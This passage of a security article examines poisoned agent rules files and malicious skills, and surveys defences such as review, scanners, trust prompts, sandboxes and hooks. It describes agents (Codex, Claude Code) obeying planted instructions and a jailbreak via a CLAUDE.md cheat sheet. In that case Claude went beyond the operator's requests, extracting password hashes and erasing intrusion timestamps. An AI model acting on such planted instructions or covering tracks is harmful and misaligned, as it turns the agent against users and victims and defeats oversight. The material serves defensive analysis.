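Nobody established how the file reached this customer. Forever showed that a web page could have delivered it and assumes that one did, but the user might have downloaded it unknowingly with something else, or an agent might have saved it while browsing. The case is good evidence that someone wrote a malicious AGENTS.md and that an agent on a real customer's machine began to follow it, but much weaker evidence that attackers are planting these files through websites. A harmless prank is unlikely given the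 connection to function-color, which was part of a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years.

### Forever's later tests

After the incident, Weizman and Samet tried the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task. Before starting, Codex changed its settings and installed the package named in the file. It ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, though in most of these the researchers had replaced that code with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once.

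As in Cisco's demonstration, the changes affect every project on the computer. Every later Codex session would start the attacker's program, and deleting the AGENTS.md file would not prevent this.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal gateway. The change actually sent Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. The next time it started in that folder, the server could reply in place of the model and send Claude Code commands to run. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the same session by having Claude Code start a helper agent.

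The 90% and 50% figures aren't a direct comparison of the two agents, because an attacker wrote one file and Forever wrote the other, and the files contained different instructions. Weizman and Samet do say, though, that Claude was much harder to fool. Claude Code also normally asks a person to approve this kind of settings change, so a user who reads the request and declines would be safer than the 50% figure suggests.

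Neither rate includes the chance that a malicious file arrives or that someone starts an agent beside it. Forever's usage figures relate to the second chance. About half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. About a quarter of all agent sessions open a browser, which could let an agent download the file that later misleads it. These figures measure exposure, not attacks, and companies that pay to have their agents monitored may use them differently from everyone else.

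Forever has a commercial reason to make the threat look serious, and the press coverage of the incident relies on its account. Bleeping Computer, a security news site, checked one part of that account and confirmed that a demonstration page could deliver a harmless file.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the rules file in its folder is working as designed. That is fair for an instruction to run `make check`, but less convincing for an instruction to change the agent's own settings, which few projects need. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a related flaw that Anthropic did patch, in which a settings file in a project could redirect Claude Code's requests before the trust prompt appeared. Forever differs in that it got the agent to write the setting itself.

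### An attacker's own CLAUDE.md

Check Point Research also describes an attacker who wrote a rules file for their own agent. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, this person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies, reaching tax records, patient files and electoral systems. Gambit Security discovered the campaign, and Check Point says researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from the attacker's servers. The records include 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI ran, over 34 sessions.

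Claude at first refused the requests because it recognised them as attacks. The operator then stopped negotiating and gave it a detailed playbook, according to VentureBeat. Thomson Reuters reports that three minutes after the suspicious prompts, the operator asked Claude to add a penetration testing cheat sheet to CLAUDE.md. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, so the text had an innocent explanation. Claude added it, and Claude Code then loaded it at the start of every session.

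In later sessions, Claude took steps the operator had not requested. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, it extracted the file that holds users' scrambled passwords and cleaned up timestamps that could have revealed the intrusion. Check Point Research says these steps were consistent with the cheat sheet.

The file was meant to weaken the model's refusals, which makes it a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to decline. Prompt injection turns an agent against its user, but here the user was the attacker and the agent did what the user wanted. The agencies never needed to load the file. Reviewing changes to rules files might catch a planted line, but it can't help when the attacker is the one reviewing them.

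The cheat sheet seems to have helped, since Claude refused before receiving it and cooperated afterwards. But nobody repeated the requests without the file, and the same text pasted into the chat might have worked just as well. Claude receives CLAUDE.md as a user message, so putting the text there probably gave it little extra authority. The clearer benefit was that the operator didn't have to persuade Claude again in every session. Check Point Research's statement that such files redefine the model's behavior "at the architecture level" therefore seems too strong.

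### Skills that change standing instructions

Many more cases of malicious skills are known, but few clearly involve changes to rules files. In February 2026, Snyk (2026), which sells security scanning, reported on 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, mostly ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. Its researchers confirmed that 76 were malicious and stole passwords, installed backdoors or sent data to attackers. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection to make the agent more likely to accept it.

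Snyk's scanner found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, according to the figures in Snyk's article. The article's headline wrongly gives 36%, which is the share of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of keys.

Snyk tells users to check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, two of OpenClaw's persistent files, because a malicious skill can alter them, but it doesn't identify any of the 76 as having done so. In an article about a campaign on ClawHub from 27 to 29 January 2026, Snyk says that attackers targeted both files and that this could permanently change the agent's behavior. "Targeted" could mean that the malware changed the files or only that it read them, since an agent's memories of its user are also worth stealing. The article suggests that attackers are interested in persistent files, but it doesn't confirm that any were poisoned.

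VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes the best-documented example of a skill that changes AGENTS.md. The skill is called devinism and is promoted as the first AI religion. Its instructions have users download and run an installer. The installer copies the skill to the user's computer and adds "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads every time it runs. Deleting the skill's folder may leave the reminders in place.

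Devinism is a self-described "benign memetic virus", and VirusTotal doesn't report that it stole anything. The case shows that someone published a working installer for this purpose, but not that a criminal used one. The method would work equally well with a harmful line, such as an instruction to always run commands without asking.

A skill called wake-up is harder to classify. It installs HEARTBEAT.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent processes every four hours. It tells the agent to recruit other agents, and it contacts an outside server for new instructions. VirusTotal thinks its current payload may be an art project or a social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, lists what appears to be the same skill among 49 that are likely malicious, because it fills the agent's memory with content an attacker controls. Both descriptions could be accurate, since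 whoever runs the server can change the instructions later.

Attackers have also used the folder where Cursor keeps its rules. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json` in the `.cursor` folder of a supposed coding challenge, which its analysts linked to a group they were already tracking. The file was designed to download and run code when a developer opened the project. This isn't a case of a poisoned rules file, because `tasks.json` is a configuration file that the editor processes, and the attack doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

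### Why the true number is unknown

Even for malicious skills, which anyone can download and inspect, the counts vary widely. Snyk found 76 and *ClawdPwned* found 49, in each case 1.9% of the skills examined. But VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 skills when it reported 314 malicious ones from a single publisher, and Snyk's article on the January campaign reports 335 that delivered the same password-stealing program. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

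The counts used different collections, dates and standards of proof. Snyk's 76 includes only cases that people confirmed by hand. A publisher who uploads hundreds of near-copies can also change the percentage without adding a new kind of attack. None of these figures is an estimate of how many developers have a poisoned rules file, since most of the malicious skills don't need to change one.

Rules files are harder to count because most of them are on private computers or in private repositories. Ordinary security software also has difficulty recognising malicious ones because, as VirusTotal points out, the attack doesn't need a suspicious process that keeps running or contacts an outside server. The agent carries out the instructions with the developer's permissions, so its commands can look like the developer's work.

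Scanners designed for skills miss cases too. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues say that Snyk's total is an undercount because they scanned only a saved copy of the marketplace. Their scanners for the most serious problems flagged between 91% and 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. However, they had found those skills by checking the ones the scanners flagged, so the test excluded any malicious skill that no scanner had flagged.

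Unit 42 found five harmful skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had started automatic screening. One began with a malicious command followed by 22 MB of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to examine. Another security company had disclosed that skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. A second skill had the agent recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. This skill resembles the credit card payload in *Bad Memory*, and a user would have little reason to report it as an attack.

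Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI providers, never through the victims' own controls. Most of those cases involve attackers using AI, so they are only indirect evidence about planted files, but the Downloads case suggests a similar problem. Forever found the AGENTS.md because its software was monitoring the agent and its researchers looked for the source of the instruction. A company that only blocked function-color would have recorded a malicious npm package and missed the AGENTS.md.

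The single poisoned file that Forever reported would represent about ten if investigators trace and publish one such file in ten, or about a thousand if they trace and publish one in a thousand. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Comparing the file with Forever's 1,300 starts from Downloads doesn't help, because those were starts of Claude Code and the file was written for Codex.

Companies that monitor agents are well placed to produce a better estimate. They could search all their customers' machines for rules files in Downloads folders, have people check who wrote the files and what instructions they contain, and publish the number of machines searched along with the number of malicious files.

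## Defences and the evidence for them

A poisoned line can do harm only if it gets into a rules file, the agent loads it into a session, the model follows it, and nothing blocks the resulting action. A team can try to stop it at each of these points. Researchers have tested several of these defences, but rarely with rules files.

### Reviewing changes to the file

Code-hosting services such as GitHub let a team require approval from named people before anyone merges a change to particular files. If the payments team sets this up for AGENTS.md, an outsider can't replace `make check` unless a maintainer approves the new command. The requirement also applies to a colleague who pastes in rules from a public collection.

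Some attacks bypass this review. The dependency in NVIDIA's demonstration created an AGENTS.md that was never committed to the project, and the file Forever found was in a Downloads folder. A pull request can also do harm before approval if a maintainer tests it with an agent. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, protecting AGENTS.md with security software and monitoring it for unexpected changes. These measures fit the attack NVIDIA demonstrated well, but nobody seems to have published a test of them.

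Review also depends on the reviewer recognising the malicious instruction. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice instructions planted in README files, the introductory pages of software projects. Fifteen people from a European university, mostly graduate students in technical subjects, reviewed three READMEs each. No one identified a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. The participants noticed nothing odd in just over half of the reviews and commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing in 40%. In the remaining three, they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but didn't identify the instruction.

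The researchers asked for comments on clarity and completeness, not security. This fairly tests what people notice in passing, but a maintainer who knows that rules files can carry attacks would read more suspiciously. The sample is also small. Even if one developer in six would spot such an instruction, there is about a 6% chance that nobody in a group of 15 would.

The experiment tested READMEs, so the result may not apply to rules files. A rules file is often shorter, which should make an extra line easier to find. But it consists almost entirely of instructions, so an added one may stand out less.

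Requiring approval for edits to a rules file adds little work if the file rarely changes. In active projects, though, edits to AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md often come about a day apart, and developers like these files largely because they can add a line as soon as the agent makes a mistake. If a colleague has to approve every new line, some developers will probably go back to correcting the agent in chat.

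### Warnings about hidden characters

Reviewers can't judge text that the screen doesn't show. After Pillar's demonstration, GitHub introduced a warning that appears on github.com when a file contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises reviewers to open such a file in an editor that displays the characters, such as VS Code, and check whether they are necessary. A developer who copies a template from a forum straight into a project won't see GitHub's warning, but VS Code highlights the characters by default.

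The warning doesn't cover visible characters that look like other characters. An attacker could replace one letter in a web address with a near-identical letter from another alphabet, so the address leads somewhere else. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, raised this problem in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). GitHub replied that it was working on a fix. Meanwhile, the curl project added an automated check that scans every file in the repository for suspicious characters.

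Checking a rules file for unusual characters takes little computation and is dependable, because a program only has to look up each character's number. Projects that use emoji or certain scripts need exceptions, but most English-language rules files could do without unusual characters. The check does not detect payloads written in ordinary text, which both AIShellJack and NVIDIA used.

### Automated scanners

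A scanner can only catch ordinary text by assessing its meaning. Kao and colleagues tested six language models and 12 scanners from LLM Guard, a toolkit for filtering text sent to language models. They asked each language model whether a README was safe. The table shows the share of files that some of these detectors flagged.

| Detector | Clean README | Payload in the README | Payload in a linked file |
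|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, banned code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| LLM Guard, banned words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

This scanner flagged most of the clean files because its banned words included "test", "hello" and "private". It would flag nearly every useful rules file too. Eight of the other scanners detected none of the payloads.

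Kao and colleagues conclude that neither scanners nor models can detect these attacks reliably without too many false alarms. GPT-4o and o3 did better than that suggests, at least when the payload was in the README itself. But every figure is a multiple of 10%, so they probably tested only about ten files of each kind. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Detection dropped sharply when the payload was in a linked file. A scanner that checks only CLAUDE.md would likewise miss a payload in a file that CLAUDE.md imports. The READMEs also contained recognisably dangerous instructions, such as copying a private file to another computer. A planted line that only names a different test script would contain much less for a detector to flag.

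Skill scanners can also miss attacks written in ordinary language. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) attributes 482 missed detections to skills that described the harmful action in words, so the scanner's rules had no command to match. One detector recognised malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no code to carry them out. More rules would catch more of these skills but could also flag more harmless ones.

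Some scanners are no better than guessing. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Cisco scanner examined the helper programs agents use to reach outside tools. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others. A team that gets a false alarm on one in six changes will soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Trust prompts

Once a poisoned file is on the developer's computer, a trust prompt may be the next defence. In May 2026, *TrustFall*, by the security company Adversa AI, compared these prompts in four command-line tools. It concerns helper programs named in a project's settings files, not rules files. These programs run with all the user's permissions and use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

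| Tool | Prompt mentions helper programs | Prompt lists them by name | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

In all four, a malicious project could start its own program as soon as the user pressed Enter, without any action by the model. An earlier version of Claude Code warned that such helpers could run code and offered to open the project without them, but Anthropic removed both the warning and the option in version 2.1.

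Claude Code showed no prompt on build servers, which automatically build and test proposed changes, because it runs there without a terminal. Adversa AI demonstrated that a pull request nobody had approved could start an attacker's program on such a server and send out the passwords and keys available to it.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It says that a user who accepts the prompt has consented to everything in the project's configuration, so the prompt worked as designed. It had previously patched flaws that let project settings take effect before the user answered. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can set that boundary but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. It also points out that Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, when a project tries to turn off permission prompts.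 Anthropic answers that the two settings cover different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of protection.

Adversa AI tested the other three tools only after Anthropic had replied. It considered the behavior a shared convention, so it decided not to report the problem to each vendor, and its account includes no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

Anthropic's criterion is clear, but Adversa AI has the better argument about the prompt's wording. A developer who trusts a project's code enough to let an agent read it hasn't necessarily agreed to run a program from it. According to Anthropic, by November 2026 the prompt listed the permission rules and extra folders that a project would grant itself. A project's approval of its own helper programs also has no effect until the user trusts the folder. But runs without a terminal still never show the prompt.

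Users learn little from any of this about a poisoned AGENTS.md, which can do harm without a helper program or special setting. Claude Code also normally stores the user's answer for the whole repository, so the user may have granted trust long before the malicious line arrives, as with Codex in the Downloads folder. It's unclear whether Gemini CLI's more informative prompt leads anyone to refuse, because Adversa AI tested what happens after someone presses Enter, not how many people read the prompt first.

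Developers put up with the prompt because pressing Enter takes almost no effort, but that is also why it offers so little protection. The better alternatives take more work. Adversa AI recommends turning off automatic approval of helper programs in a managed settings file, which a project can't override. Its chief technology officer said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company hasn't often seen such settings in use.

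Adversa AI recommends that agents on build servers run only on changes that someone has already reviewed. This would stop the attack Adversa AI demonstrated, but teams would lose automatic help with pull requests from strangers, where they may want it most.

### Whether the model resists

If the file loads, the model may still refuse the payload. But a model that resists one attack can fail against another, as Opus 4.7 did in *Bad Memory*.

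Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code covers the case where this resistance fails. In its guide to permissions, Anthropic tells users that a sandbox still limits shell commands if a prompt injection gets past Claude's decision-making. This advice is about limiting the damage and doesn't include an estimate of how often Claude would obey a poisoned CLAUDE.md.

A low injection rate in ordinary tests wouldn't settle the question either, because those tests usually put the payload where the agent has little reason to obey it. *INFUSE* (2026) describes two such cases. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, exposed cloud credentials after a fake audit notice appeared in a command's output. Another agent refused a request to enable remote login that it found in a file of sample data, calling it social engineering. Sample data shouldn't contain instructions, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring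 them.

A rules file is harder to defend because it is supposed to contain instructions. One defence in *INFUSE* puts the user's task in brackets and tells the agent to follow only the instructions inside them. A team using this defence would have to decide whether AGENTS.md goes inside the brackets. If it stays outside, the agent should ignore legitimate instructions such as `make check` along with the payload. If it goes inside, the payload gets the same authority as the user's request.

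Kao and colleagues suggest that agents should treat certain actions, such as sending files out or running shell commands, with more suspicion, whichever document the instruction comes from. This suits rules files better because it doesn't depend on identifying who wrote the line. But `make check` is a shell command too, so the agent would still have to distinguish normal commands from suspicious ones.

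The agent they tested, which ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, was inconsistent about this. It sent out a private file in six of seven trials when the README told it to upload the file to an online storage service, but in only one of seven when the README told it to email the file, though the harm would be much the same either way. The researchers think the model had learned to be careful with email but not with ordinary file operations.

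A more suspicious model would also make rules files less useful, because it might ignore genuine instructions that look odd, such as the payments team's ban on retrying after a timeout. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode may catch some of the main model's mistakes, but it has to make the same kind of judgement.

### Permission rules, sandboxes and hooks

Enforced controls still work when the payload has misled the model. The payments team's permission rule for `config/live-keys.env`, for example, would block the model's usual file tools and common commands that print the file, such as `cat`. If any settings file denies an action, no other settings file can allow it, so a malicious project can't lift the ban by shipping its own settings.

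On its own, this rule doesn't cover a Python script that opens the file itself. If an attacker replaced `make check` with such a script, the harness would check only the command to run the script, not what the script does.

A sandbox closes much of that gap. It limits what a command can reach, and the operating system applies the same limits to any program the command starts. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the file paths from its permission rules to the sandbox's limits, so the attacker's script couldn't read the keys either. If the script tried to send other data to an unfamiliar address, Claude Code would ask the user first.

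There is some evidence that sandboxes stop real attempts to steal data. In Kao and colleagues' tests, the agent OpenDevin found the private file, then wrote and ran the correct command to copy it to the attacker's server. The attack failed only because OpenDevin's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. In Waizman's test of Codex, a block on network access likewise kept the copied credentials on the computer.

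A sandbox still has to let the agent change the project's code, which is all NVIDIA's attack required. For the same reason, blocking the terminal wasn't enough to prevent harm in AIShellJack's tests.

As of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands could by default read most of the computer, including the folders where developers usually keep login keys. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. Administrators can change both defaults. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so file tools, MCP helper programs and hooks run outside it. To isolate those too, a team has to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

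Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, a misled agent could send out any key it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox by changing certain files. Even with both limits, an agent allowed to contact a website could leak data through that site.

For many developers, using a sandbox is more convenient than working without one, because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one. However, some tools don't work inside the sandbox, new web addresses need approval, and the June version didn't run directly on Windows.

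Hooks can enforce rules that a fixed list of commands and paths can't express. The payments team could write one that blocks any commit containing text formatted like a live payment key. Claude Code can run the hook before the commit, and the model can't override it. The script that worked in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays blocked commits the same way, though it guarded against a mistake rather than an attack.

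The team has to write and maintain the hook, and it will catch only what its author thought of. An attacker could probably get past it by having the agent encode the key first. Dhuri's filter has the same limit because it blocks only requests on its list. ContextCov can generate checks automatically, but it may also enforce a planted rule.

### How many written rules a control can enforce

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls Claude Code offered in August 2026 to test whether built-in controls could enforce most of what developers write. If they could, teams could move their important rules into settings and worry less about whether the agent obeys them.

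Yan split the files into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". Yan then used Claude Sonnet 5 to classify whether breaking each rule could cause a security or privacy harm and, if so, whether Claude Code had a built-in control for it. Permission rules, permission modes and sandboxes counted as controls, but hooks didn't because a developer has to write code for them. The model labelled 870 of the rules as security rules and matched 144 of those (16.6%) to a control.

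A control was supposed to cover the whole rule, including any conditions, without also blocking many safe actions. A permission rule can do this for "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a package to the public, by name. No permission rule or sandbox setting can do it for "Never put secrets in logs", because neither can determine which text is secret and which output is a log.

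Two security practitioners separately checked 180 of the lines without seeing the model's answers. After they settled their disagreements, Yan estimated that 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control under the strict standard (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The estimate was 14.3% under a looser standard, which only required a control to target the right command, path or website. Yan therefore reports a range of about 4% to 16%, which reflects the choice of standard more than sampling error.

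Only about 35% of the matches the model reported met the strict standard. It often overlooked conditions, such as the one in a rule to run `npm publish` only when making a release. A permission rule can always block the command or always ask the user, but it can't check whether a release is due.

The strict figure may understate what a team can do. If a person always makes the releases by hand, a complete ban on `npm publish` does that team no harm, even though it goes further than the written rule. The count also leaves out hooks and other added checks. The model classified about half of the 870 rules as ones that extra code could enforce, but nobody checked those classifications.

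Yan's search also missed some rules. In 50 files that one of the practitioners read in full, it had found 63 of 95 security rules (66.3%), and it tended to miss those written as plain statements. The projects were mostly new and obscure, and 58% had no stars on GitHub. When Yan repeated the part of the study done by the model on Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' collection of CLAUDE.md files, 25.1% of the rules had a matching control, compared with 16.6% in the main sample. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but built-in controls covered only a minority of the rules in both collections.

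Yan checked only whether a suitable control existed, not whether the team had turned it on or whether it would stop an attacker. Anthropic warns that a ban on a command doesn't match the same program when the agent runs it by its full path, so the rule against `npm publish` can be bypassed. A model that runs the command by mistake will probably use the usual form, which the rule blocks, but a payload could specify the full path.

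Developers also can't tell from the file which rules a control enforces. Yan suggests that tools should label those rules and mark the rest as advice. Developers could still write in plain language, so rules files would remain almost as convenient. The labels would show a team where it is relying on the model alone, but they wouldn't detect a poisoned line.

Until a tool does this, a team can go through its rules by hand. In the payments file, a permission rule backed by a sandbox could protect `config/live-keys.env`, and another could block plain `pytest`. The rules about whole cents and timeouts would remain instructions to the model unless the team wrote its own tests for them.
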